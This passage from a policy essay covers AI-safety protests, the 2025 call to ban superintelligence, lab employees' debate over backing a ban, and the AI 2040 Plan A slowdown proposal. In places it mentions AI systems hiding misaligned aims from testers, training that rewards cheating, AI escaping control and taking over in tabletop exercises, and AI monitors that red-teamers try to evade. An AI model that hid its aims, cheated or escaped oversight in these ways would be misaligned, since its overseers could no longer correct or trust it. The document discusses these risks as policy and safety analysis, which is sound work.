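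Stop AI had used riskier methods from the beginning. In February 2025, months before the hunger strikes, its members chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat in front of it. A jury convicted one of them, 68-year-old Wynd Kaufmyn, in 2026, according to the SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*. The AI researcher Stuart Russell testified as an expert witness at her trial. She was sentenced to two weeks in jail, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, and she too was shifting her attention from the companies to City Hall. Reichstadter spent five days in May 2026 on top of a bridge in Washington, protesting against AI and the war in Iran. Police closed lanes while they negotiated with him, and the Associated Press' *Protester comes down from atop Washington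 bridge* reported periodic traffic jams.

Some campaigners feared that talk of extinction would inspire violence. In December 2025 a Stop AI member, Sam Kirchner, disappeared after police warned that he might be a violent threat to OpenAI, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence. These cases give lab employees a reason to be wary of joining a protest, even if they agree with its demand. The cases do not show that peaceful protest causes violence, and Transformer argued that organised politics gives angry people a safer outlet.

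Anthropic became the main target again in November 2026. Protesters gathered at its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and police made arrests, according to Katsuyama (2026), in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*. Four days later a protester using the name Elliot Callender began posting daily updates on a new hunger strike there.

Callender wanted Anthropic to stop recursive self-improvement, stop training and developing AI, and spend at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, according to Davis (2026) in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*. Like Reichstadter, Callender would settle for less. Meeting any one of eight conditions would end the strike, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). Several others joined Callender in skipping a Thanksgiving meal.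 Such commitment remained unusual. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, found a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates consider the danger and how willing they are to take drastic measures.

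## The 2025 calls to prohibit superintelligence, and which insiders signed

On 22 October 2025, a month after Sheremet ended his fast outside DeepMind, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. More than 130,000 people have signed it. By November, the signatories included 15 people then employed at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but none of those companies' leaders. That autumn, employees of all three labs also argued on an online forum about whether to support a ban in public, and gave unusually frank reasons.

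### The two conditions for lifting the ban

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* consists of one sentence and a short introduction. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that ..." and "strong public buy-in". The organisers did not say who would enforce the ban or how to measure consensus or public support.

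Stuart Russell, who signed, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). In his view, it would simply require adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers think has a significant chance of causing human extinction. Similarly, drug companies must already show that a medicine is safe before they can sell it.

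As Russell's reading shows, this is a conditional prohibition and not a full halt, because the ban would cover one type of system and would end once its conditions were met. Anthropic could have trained its next model the following day, unless that model was likely to outperform all humans at nearly everything.

Russell made the demand sound milder than it is. It requires public support as well as safety, so the ban would remain in force if most people didn't want superintelligence, even if every expert thought it was safe. Nobody could meet the scientific condition in 2025, so the ban would have started at once and lasted for an unknown time.

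Dean Ball, who had written the 2024 op-ed with Kokotajlo on transparency, called the statement counterproductive. According to Mowshowitz, Ball thought that only a global body could enforce such a ban, and that a body with so much power would itself be dangerous. He also did not see how existing research could continue under a rule that superintelligence must first be proven safe. He added that he would have kept quiet if the signatories had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence.

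Ball's position surprised Kokotajlo, who had signed the statement and had assumed that the organisers included its conditions to win over people like Ball. Kokotajlo considered the statement "basically common sense", though he accepted that it was not a detailed policy and that much work remained. He also remembered hearing at OpenAI that the company needed to sell the public on AGI, or people would be angry and not let it build AGI. The condition about public support would give the public a veto.

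Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied to Ball that people were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball responded that restrictions on child labour are far easier to enforce. Tegmark's comparison supports signing a statement of principle, but it doesn't show how to enforce a ban on superintelligence. Researchers have since drafted an international agreement that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, which at least gives critics a specific proposal to examine.

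Campaigners repeated the demand in March 2026 in the Pro-Human AI Declaration. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a web page that collects signatures for the declaration, includes the same ban with the same two conditions, along with a demand that nobody design AI systems able to improve themselves autonomously. This second demand could restrict the labs much sooner, since they may automate a lot of AI research before they have anything that clearly counts as superintelligence.

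### Public support

The statement had more than 15,000 signatures on its first day and almost 65,000 by the end of October, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. An undated counter on the statement's website shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The institute's list of open letters, updated in March 2026 or later, gives 134,015. The counter's figure is probably lower because it is older. The institute checks email addresses and filters out duplicates, but it contacts only some signatories directly.

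The best-known signatories came from groups that rarely agree. They included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; Prince Harry; and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

The institute also surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that 64 per cent wanted superhuman AI either banned outright or suspended until proven safe, according to SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025). Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 per cent thought nobody should ever develop it, and 34 per cent would accept it only after confirmation that it was safe and controllable. Nearly half of the 64 per cent therefore wanted a stricter ban than the one in the statement.

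Fortune (2025) reported Tegmark's claim that 95 per cent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5 per cent who supported unregulated development. But some of those people may want companies to build superintelligence under strict rules, so the 64 per cent figure is a better measure of support for a ban, though it comes from a group that was campaigning for one.

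### Current and former lab staff who signed

SiliconANGLE reported that the signatories on the first day included two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. By November, six people at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI had signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). The institute found no signatories among current staff at Meta or xAI. Its October newsletter had mentioned researchers from Meta, but they may have left the company, or one of the two accounts may be wrong. Peng Zhang of the Chinese developer Z.ai was the only chief executive to sign among the eight companies the institute checked.

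Fifteen people is a tiny share of three companies with thousands of employees. In 2023, 38 people from DeepMind alone signed the sentence on extinction, as did the chief executives of all three labs. Far fewer employees were willing to sign a call for a ban than a warning, although some may never have seen the new statement.

The institute's November count left out former employees. Kokotajlo is one clear example of an insider critic who signed, and Geoffrey Hinton is the most famous former lab employee on the list. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on AI, left Google in May 2023. He said he left so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google. He also said Google had acted very responsibly, so at that point he was criticising the direction of the technology more than his former employer.

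His public requests have become stricter since then. By the end of May 2023, when Fortune (2023) was already calling him a former Google engineer, he had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, which proposed no particular policy. In June 2024 he endorsed the Right to Warn letter, which called for disclosure. In October 2025 he backed a conditional prohibition, which still falls short of a full halt.

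### Why some lab staff would not support a ban

The forum debate began with a post addressed to lab employees who feared extinction and would privately prefer a ban to the current race. Its two authors wanted these employees to say so in public, but didn't ask anyone to resign. They argued that an employee could keep trying to help one lab win while openly saying that it would be better to stop every lab.

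The paper compared the situation to a stag hunt, another problem from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all go after it, but each can catch a rabbit alone, so a hunter who doubts the others will settle for a rabbit. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is the best choice for anyone who expects it from the others. If the AI race resembles a stag hunt, employees who say they would welcome a ban make one more likely. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, such statements will achieve much less without a way to enforce an agreement.

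Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, offered partial support. He wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knew how to stop it from killing everyone seemed "really bad", and that he wished people could coordinate not to do it. Many readers thanked him. But Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind pointed out that people could agree with all of this even if they expected the labs to solve alignment in time or opposed any government ban.

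An OpenAI employee who was happy to be making AI more capable rejected a pause or a ban on AGI, arguing that it would deprive people of AI's benefits, break promises and create a compute overhang. A compute overhang is computing power that builds up during a pause. If companies kept buying chips while forbidden to train larger models, they could make a sudden leap once the pause ended, leaving everyone else less time to adapt than if progress had been gradual.

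Yet the same person thought that dangerous superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity and would "happily support" banning it in advance, a position close to the October statement. The disagreement was mainly about timing, because this employee thought AI had only a tiny chance of killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades. The employee reasoned that killing everyone would be very hard, and that many people would try to prevent it as the danger became apparent. This reasoning already assumes that humanity responds well, so the low estimate is a weak argument against any particular response, including a ban, which might be one of the things that keeps the risk low.

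Another participant had signed the 2023 pause letter but now thought it somewhat premature. This person argued that a pause would probably have to end at some point, so it might be better to save it until there is firmer evidence of misalignment and AI systems can help with alignment research. An early call for a pause could also use up political goodwill that campaigners would need later. But someone would have to recognise the right moment, and if AI research speeds up sharply, there may be little time to agree on anything.

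Nanda made the most detailed case against speaking out. He had been willing to make a public statement before, as the only current employee to sign the Right to Warn letter under his own name. But he did not consider a ban "remotely politically tractable", and he expected governments to implement one badly even if some important people supported it. If he campaigned for a policy, he would choose one more likely to happen. He also did not think alignment was so hard that every plan based on current methods was bound to fail.

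These two beliefs support each other. Even an unlikely ban may be humanity's best chance if alignment is almost hopeless. But if alignment could well succeed, a researcher may do more good by persuading a lab to use safer methods than by campaigning for a ban that is never enacted.

Nanda also thought that speaking out would reduce his influence. He expected a public call for a ban either to go unnoticed or to annoy people at the lab. He feared that senior managers would start to see safety researchers as "radical troublemakers" and listen to them less. He was not worried that a lab would fire someone for speaking out, because that would create a martyr. Writing an internal memo or raising the subject in company-wide channels seemed to him more effective and less risky.

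Nanda said that employees usually need permission to give interviews, and that company press offices often insist on the right to edit podcasts. A researcher who caused embarrassing headlines would probably not get permission again. He considered this normal for a large company. He admitted that podcast listeners who assumed he was speaking freely might draw some wrong conclusions, but he thought the benefits outweighed this.

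### Staff who favoured a moratorium

An Anthropic employee who worked on making models more capable took a much stronger position, calling the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless". The employee was about 70 per cent confident that stopping all progress in AI capabilities for the next few decades would be a substantial improvement, and more confident if the moratorium began later.

The confidence depended on a moratorium having enough political support to avoid a severe backlash, and on it covering better hardware and algorithms as well as the training of new models. This broader coverage would remove much of the compute overhang. The employee probably preferred a five- to tenfold slowdown, with the option of a pause, and did not campaign for a moratorium in 2025 because the public did not yet seem ready. Even such a moratorium is not a full halt in the sense used here, because it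 would be temporary and would not have to start immediately.

The employee stayed at Anthropic because it seemed good for that company in particular to have more influence, even though the work sped up the race. If large numbers of people at other labs had felt the same way, the employee would probably have quit. A coordinated pause follows the same reasoning and has the same weakness, since everyone may wait for everyone else to stop first.

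This employee often expressed such views inside Anthropic and had not found that doing so caused social problems, but suspected that other labs might be different. A former employee of both OpenAI and DeepMind remembered "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, especially at OpenAI, though there was often nothing specific to fear. For a time this person hardly cared about keeping the job at OpenAI but was still scared of angering people enough to lose it. Nanda's account of managers and press offices may therefore only partly explain why employees stay quiet.

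### Soares's reply

Nate Soares disputed Nanda's reasoning. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for a worldwide stop. He said policymakers are unsure whether the race to superintelligence is real and whether it is dangerous, so they look to the labs for a signal. If researchers there never say that the world would be better off without the race, he argued, officials conclude that it can't be so bad, and the political support Nanda thought was missing never develops.

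Soares distinguished between saying that AI carries a lot of risk, which the labs' leaders had done many times, and saying "please shut everyone down including me". He said several elected officials had told him they noticed that nobody at the labs was saying the latter. Nanda asked to hear more about these conversations, and doubted that a few more researchers would change anything when Hinton was already speaking out and the labs' chief executives were not calling for a stop. Nanda would have been "pretty shocked" if more than 50 lab employees were willing to call for one. Soares thought that even 12 respected people at a single lab could make the idea easier to discuss there, and that colleagues and eventually executives might follow.

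Both sides had thin evidence, since Soares relied on private conversations and Nanda on his experience of one company. A third participant argued that politicians became interested in AI after ChatGPT because they could see what it did, which would suggest that demonstrations change more minds than brave statements. But the two can also work together, since a politician frightened by a demonstration may still want to know whether experts support a ban.

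Soares suggested that Nanda mention in passing during interviews that the situation was ridiculous and that stopping would be better, then go on to talk about technical work. If a lab would not allow even that, he thought an alignment researcher should consider leaving and telling the public why, as Kokotajlo had done. He argued that companies use their alignment research to justify dangerous work, so the researchers help reassure the public even if they say nothing misleading themselves.

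Nanda replied that a press office's caution is little evidence of how a company makes safety decisions, because different people handle each. He also doubted that mass resignations would deprive a lab of its excuse, because much of the ordinary work of making a model follow instructions can pass for alignment research, and most of the people who do it would stay. Soares accepted that large companies are often incoherent, and recommended that researchers who receive a warning use this by asking senior managers whether they want to enforce it.

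### The statement that some supporters would not sign

The people who wrote the forum post also circulated a short statement in favour of banning superintelligence. They sent it to people who had worked on alignment or other technical AI safety problems, mostly outside the frontier labs. It expressed roughly the view of the alignment researcher Lucius Bushnaq, who supported "some form of global ban or pause" because he thought the current race would probably produce a superintelligence that killed everyone. Some people who agreed still declined to sign.

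Many disliked the wording because they found a term ambiguous, wanted to include another concern or would have put the idea differently. The organisers answered that almost everyone has a favourite wording, and that a long, careful text with few signatures would do little to inform the public. But they agreed that people had a good reason not to sign if the statement did not accurately reflect their beliefs.

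Others did not want to support a permanent ban, because the statement included no way to lift it. The organisers replied that any law can be repealed, and that scientific agreement and public demand could end this one, but they admitted that the ban might then outlast the danger. The Future of Life Institute's two conditions directly address this objection, though they were also what Ball most disliked about its statement.

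Some researchers felt qualified to judge the risk but not to recommend a policy. Others wanted to save their political influence until after a catastrophe, when governments might be more willing to act. The organisers argued that the public needs to understand the danger beforehand to respond sensibly, and that silence now would leave the debate to people who dismiss it. They suggested that researchers who just did not want to stand out could promise to sign once a certain number of colleagues had.

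One reader blamed the organisers' approach, saying they seemed to have written the statement before looking for signatures. The reader said they should have asked the researchers they most wanted what they would sign, then revised the text until enough of them agreed. Another person, who had been quietly circulating the Future of Life Institute's statement, praised this advice and thought the institute had secured some of its major signatories first.

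## The 2026 Plan A proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040

In July 2026 the team behind *AI 2027* published the policy proposals it had promised. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, presents another detailed scenario, but as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Kokotajlo had asked for disclosure in 2024 and signed a call to ban superintelligence in 2025. In *Plan A* he explained how governments could delay it and why he preferred a delay to a shutdown.

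*AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists his co-authors as Larsen, Lifland, Dean, Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research. Scott Alexander wrote some of the text but left his name off, partly so he could discuss it more freely.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that many ambitious plans for AI prove unworkable once someone works out what carrying them out would involve, so he wrote his own as a scenario. This made it hard for readers to tell what the authors wanted from what they expected, a criticism Kokotajlo accepted that July in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In the scenario, for example, foreigners receive smaller payouts from AI's profits than Americans do, which he expects to happen but would not choose.

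### Five options for the next president

The scenario assumes that AI dominates the American election of 2028. The president who takes office in 2029 then has five broad options.

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D, for "default" | Lets its labs race, with AI taking over more and more research and military work |
| C | Slows its labs by a few months at most, so that it stays ahead of China |
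| B | Does the same, but also sabotages Chinese AI projects to gain time |
| A | Agrees with China to slow down, and each country checks the other |
| S, for "shut it all down" | Agrees with other countries that nobody will create new AI models, though existing ones stay in use |

Kokotajlo thinks that a few months would almost certainly not be enough to solve alignment. Like Saunders, he worries that a misaligned system could hide its aims from the people testing it. Researchers might have to abandon a design and start again several times before reaching superintelligence. If the race continues, he thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the group wanted to spread the change over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

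### What the two countries would agree

Plan A's central rule bans "intelligence explosions", meaning recursive self-improvement at full speed. Development would stop completely for about six months in 2029 while the two countries set up monitoring, then resume at roughly the pace of recent decades. By the mid-2030s AI would match the best human experts in nearly every profession, and the countries would pause again until they knew how to align anything smarter. If they still didn't know how by 2040, they could extend the pause for as long as they liked.

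Labs would also have to publish their frontier research as they did it, including model designs, training methods and activity logs from their training data centres. Conversations with customers would stay private, and labs would not release their trained models, so that terrorists could not strip out the safeguards. Outside scientists and rival companies could look for dangerous work, and a chief executive or a president would find it much harder to train AI to be secretly loyal to them. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this transparency as the heart of the scheme. Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough, but he did not trust auditors to resist pressure or to spot everything. He also thinks full publication may be the part governments are least likely to adopt.

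Publication and the ban on intelligence explosions would together let other companies and countries catch up. Plan A supports this because of the risk that whoever controlled the only advanced AI could dominate everyone else. Publication would also be a large concession to China, which would get to see American algorithms. In return, the United States would keep its lead in computing power.

The rest of the deal addresses compute overhang, which would grow as companies kept building data centres during the slowdown. Plan A would therefore let each country destroy the other's new data centres. The chips could be built to stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival government. The United States could also put its new data centres in Mongolia, and China could put its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them without attacking the owner's home territory. When critics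 doubted that Canadians would agree, Kokotajlo replied that the two governments could pick another country.

Plan A includes "mutually assured compute destruction" as a last resort. Instead of a global regulator, each government would regulate its own labs, and the others would object if they saw something alarming. For example, a Chinese company might develop AI that kept learning after release, which would undermine safety tests done beforehand. The United States might respond by threatening tariffs, and would destroy data centres only if it was terrified.

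*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes short of destroying chips. One of Plan A's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and thought even a loose arrangement would be better than a race. This omission is still serious, because the two governments would often argue about risks that nobody can measure. Plan A's authors most fear that regulators will approve a dangerous system by mistake, probably in the early years, when regulators have the least experience.

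### How the pause would be used

Plan A places the second pause at expert level because it argues that people could control AI of that ability even if it were misaligned. AI systems from several companies would monitor everything each system did. Other systems would try to get past these monitors so that engineers could fix the weaknesses.

With more time, researchers could also clean up the training data, which now sometimes rewards cheating, and adjust their methods until the models were honest under normal conditions. Nobody could prove that these models would stay honest in every situation, but huge numbers of them, thinking perhaps 100 times faster than people, could work on designs that made such a proof possible. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone would manage this in a decade, but he thinks a few years might be enough with the models' help.

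### Checking that nobody cheats

Under Plan A, the two countries would have to locate the chips, but would not need to trust each other. Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that inspectors could follow new chips from the production line, because only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them. Most existing chips are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records would help to trace the rest. *Plan A* estimates that the two countries could account for 98.5 per cent of the chips. They would then move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side could install monitoring equipment and send auditors.

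For the remaining 1.5 per cent, Plan A considers a scenario in which China hides smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station, and estimates how quickly a secret project there could advance. In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan said such a project could have at most about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading labs had before the deal. Alexander reports that the project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

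Kokotajlo adds that anyone who expects a small secret project to reach superintelligence in two years should expect today's much larger labs to do so in months. His argument is a good reason to fear the current race, but it doesn't make a secret project easier to stop.

Because of smuggling, even the Chinese government may not know where all the chips in China are, so it could sincerely want a deal and still be unable to prove that it was complying. Kokotajlo favors either enforcing America's export controls properly or repealing them.

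He estimates that developing and making the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Governments could begin without the hardware by switching data centres off and sending inspectors to check that the chips were cold. But the chips would earn nothing while they were off, and a crash programme to build the monitored replacements would take 6 to 18 months. It would be much cheaper to develop kits in advance that let existing data centres serve customers but prevent large training runs.

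Other researchers also think much of the verification Plan A needs is possible. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, set out workable ways to verify international agreements on AI, but expected severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons. Plan A mainly requires monitoring large data centres, which is easier.

The equipment is still at an early stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot system, which runs on a single rack of Nvidia chips, and another firm's test site, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a draft design for equipment that could be added to existing data centres, invites experts to point out its mistakes. A system that works on one rack may not withstand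 a determined government, and the cost of the full version can only be estimated until someone builds it.

### Growth, jobs and the authors' odds

Plan A projects very fast economic growth, so "slowdown" is a misleading name for it. Once AI can do what human experts do, the number of AI workers can grow as fast as factories make chips and robots, which might double once or twice a year. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85 per cent in 2032–33. Governments become alarmed and limit growth to one doubling a year by capping computing power and robots and selling permits for them.

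Money from the permits pays for a "citizens' dividend", which Alexander puts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. By 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work. Kokotajlo thinks people would enjoy the wealth but find the social changes "very bewildering and scary".

These figures depend on AI and robots replacing human workers almost everywhere, with few delays. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi pointed out that the plan itself could survive much slower growth. But slower growth would mean smaller dividends, and governments might find it harder to keep public support.

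The authors' individual estimates of the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it range from 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo cited a risk of total catastrophe of about 15 per cent even if governments did so, and compared it to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". Together these estimates imply a 4 to 17 per cent chance that governments adopt such a plan and the world avoids catastrophe.

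He recommends it anyway because he thinks the alternatives are worse and that what is politically possible can change quickly. He noted that the Trump administration had gone from opposing AI regulation to ordering Anthropic to stop deploying a Claude model. His group has run about 100 tabletop exercises, and in several of them the United States and China agreed to shut AI down, though usually only after a system had escaped and it was too late.

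### Kokotajlo's case against a shutdown

Kokotajlo's main objection to Plan S is that it would not last. A new president could abandon it, and labs would then race again without having learned much about alignment. Alexander cites two precedents from arms control. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026. In about two of the group's exercises, governments capped computing power for AI development without seeing what the labs used it for. Alignment research made little progress, a new administration lifted the cap, and misaligned AI took over. The group designed these exercises itself, so they illustrate the argument more than they test it.

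Under Plan A, governments could also let the legal labs advance just fast enough to stay ahead of covert projects. If the legal labs stopped, a covert project would eventually overtake them. Alexander argues that chips and algorithms would probably also keep improving until someone could train a dangerous model on a university laboratory's equipment.

A shutdown would also mean giving up the benefits of human-level AI, which Kokotajlo regards as weak enough to control but strong enough to make everyone rich. Alexander adds that AI might reduce other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and that the cumulative risk from these dangers grows the longer AI is delayed.

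The argument about durability also counts against Plan A. A deal signed in 2029 would have to survive the elections of 2032 and 2036, and it would require far more from governments than a shutdown would. Kokotajlo answers that countries would have more to lose by leaving as their economies came to depend on the deal. But the wealth from the deal could also make them reluctant to destroy data centres to enforce it.

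He said "Maybe I would switch" if Plan S turned out to be more feasible and more stable. Evidence that countries could keep such agreements for decades would make him more inclined to do so. He also thinks that anyone who is really afraid of regulators' mistakes should prefer a shutdown, and that a shutdown would spare people a great deal of social upheaval. One author wrote in a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

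Kokotajlo prefers a slowdown because of a judgement about politics, not because he thinks AI is safe enough to continue. He says nobody can predict what will be politically possible in a few years, so this judgement is much less secure than his case against racing.

### Davidson's alternative

Tom Davidson, who commented on a draft of Plan A, worries that a failed deal could be more dangerous than no deal. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he compares the world to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with firewood.

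His calculation uses Plan A's own figures. Computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. Each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The explosion would therefore be 5 × 5 = 25 times faster if the deal failed in 2033, and 5⁴ = 625 times faster if it failed in 2040. What would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040.

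Davidson doubts that the threat to destroy data centres would prevent this. Inspectors might take days to notice cheating, and the cheating country could use that time to copy its best models elsewhere and prepare to defend its data centres. The other country might also decide not to act. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects retaliation if it attacks. Under Plan A, if the United States cheated, China would have to destroy American data centres knowing that it would lose its own in return, so the fear of retaliation would discourage China from responding. Both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop a quick recovery, and by then these might make up most of the economy.

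Kokotajlo replied that a country would hold back only if it thought the danger was modest, and that the world would still be better prepared than it is now. But a frightened government might also hold back because acting would ruin it. And a government that misjudged the danger would be making the mistake that most worries the authors.

Davidson would start by banning new data centres and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. If that turned out to be the wrong choice, governments could allow more chips later, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable existing chips.

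Kokotajlo called this "a very reasonable alternative plan" but preferred his own for several reasons. Nobody can uninvent an algorithm. New kinds of AI are more likely to break existing safety methods than larger versions of familiar ones. Extra chips would also let labs use safer but less efficient designs, such as models that reason in readable English. If a safe design needed ten times as much computing power, a growing supply of chips could provide it within a year or two. Davidson accepts that this last advantage is big, and that secret projects can steal software more easily than hardware.

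*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, questions whether speed is a major cause of the risk, since much may depend on how well people understand alignment by then. Davidson thinks this depends on how dangerous the world would be without a deal. If an intelligence explosion is almost certain to kill everyone, a faster one adds little risk. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented any explosion, Plan A could cause one.

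He also fears that China would gain so much ground under the deal that it could win a later race and place the world under a single dictator. Even so, he thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would increase the risk of Chinese domination.

### People who want a stricter plan

Soares called Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he had seen, but doubted that it would work as written, according to thezvi. He expects people working with AI on alignment to reach wrong answers and proceed anyway. He hopes the attempt would produce enough evidence to persuade world leaders to switch to a shutdown. Kokotajlo agrees that officials might approve AI that only seems aligned, but he thinks publication and a slower pace would give them a reasonable chance of noticing.

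In the discussion of the announcement, one participant preferred a shutdown lasting more than 25 years, or heavy limits on chips, which might give a delay of 15 to 30 years. Another suggested using the extra decades to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide what to do about AI. One of the authors answered that a large increase in intelligence across the whole population was very unlikely even within 60 years.

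Another critic wanted almost the opposite of Plan A's rule on publication. This critic feared that researchers would discover an algorithm efficient enough that it could produce superintelligence on modest hardware, which would make controlling data centres useless. The critic therefore proposed criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI research, similar to American restrictions on military radar and nuclear weapons. The United States and China would also have officials working inside each other's labs.

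An author replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe, but was open to it if governments supported it and someone could reduce the harm. Another participant pointed out that if officials from both countries learned of the efficient algorithm, each government could run it in secret. The critic conceded that this would probably still end in extinction within three years, but defended the restrictions as a way to delay the discovery.

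Neither Plan A nor secrecy would deal well with a breakthrough that allowed AI to advance without enormous numbers of chips. Plan A would reveal the breakthrough to everyone, while secrecy would leave it with two governments that distrust each other. Plan A depends on progress continuing to require chips on that scale. One participant estimated that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which would make such a breakthrough unlikely but not impossible.

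### People who reject the premise

Many opponents see no reason to slow down. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the scenario so implausible that he hardly knew where to begin, because he does not believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Others think superintelligence is a long way off, or that companies will fix alignment as they go.

Alexander's reply addresses accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. He argues that if powerful AI is close, even his slow version of the future would bring more growth and earlier cures than they are asking for. If it is not close, he admits he is "wrong about everything" and thinks the choice of plan would hardly matter.

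He is right that anyone who accepts his forecast has little to gain from going faster. But if the forecast is wrong, governments might impose expensive controls on chips and research to prevent something that was never going to happen. Plan A reduces this risk somewhat, because the deal begins only after several alarming incidents have convinced the American government to act.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers a different complaint, that the plan fixes too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error. The paper says this gets the proposal backwards. Kokotajlo expects governments to muddle through and to change both the length of the pause and the level at which it begins.

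### Starting without China

Kokotajlo changed his mind about one important part of the plan. Richard Ngo, who had helped improve the scenario, thought it relied too heavily on a race with China. Kokotajlo came to agree that the United States should regulate its own labs first and then ask China to do the same.

One reason is timing, since the deal in Plan A begins only in 2029, after his median date for fully automated AI research. He suggested that American labs should use at most 20 per cent of their computing power for research and training, compared with perhaps about half now. He guessed that this would slow progress by a quarter to a half. China might catch up a little, but he expects it to slow too, because many of its advances build on American ones. He admitted that he had not worked this out in detail.

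### Which kind of demand this is

Plan A is a coordinated pause agreed between governments, not labs. It includes much stronger disclosure than the Right to Warn letter sought, and oversight by national regulators. The second pause is also a conditional prohibition, since nobody may build superintelligence until researchers have solved alignment.

Plan A falls short of a full halt. Labs would keep developing frontier AI until the mid-2030s, and although the second pause could last indefinitely, there would be a condition for starting again. Plan S comes much closer because it would end the creation of new models everywhere, though not until 2029 in the scenario. Kokotajlo's later suggestion would slow American labs down before China had agreed to anything, so it is not a coordinated pause.

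People can also welcome part of Plan A without accepting the slowdown. Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, disagreed with some of it but praised its proposals to share research and spread access to AI. Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, was grateful that someone had produced a plan. He said it was far from perfect and challenged its critics to write a better one.

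## The Pacing the Frontier statement of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, in the same month as *Plan A*, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI down. Most signatories still worked at frontier labs, so they were not insider critics, but their views provide a baseline for judging the views of those who left. If former employees want roughly what their old colleagues want, it is less surprising that few of them demand a full halt.

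The statement also shows that opinion inside the labs had moved. By November 2025, only 15 current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed that year's call to prohibit superintelligence. *Pacing the Frontier* had more than 1,000 signatories from the same companies on its first day. The comparison exaggerates the change, because the new request was much milder and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, so their employees could sign it without contradicting their employer.

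### The events of June and July

On 4 June Anthropic published a paper on recursive self-improvement by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, one of the company's co-founders. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code, and engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Favaro and Clark warned that AI might soon improve itself with little human involvement, and they wanted the world to have a verifiable way of pausing before that happened. They were asking for the means to pause, as the July signatories later did, although Fortune (2026) described this as urging an industry-wide pause.

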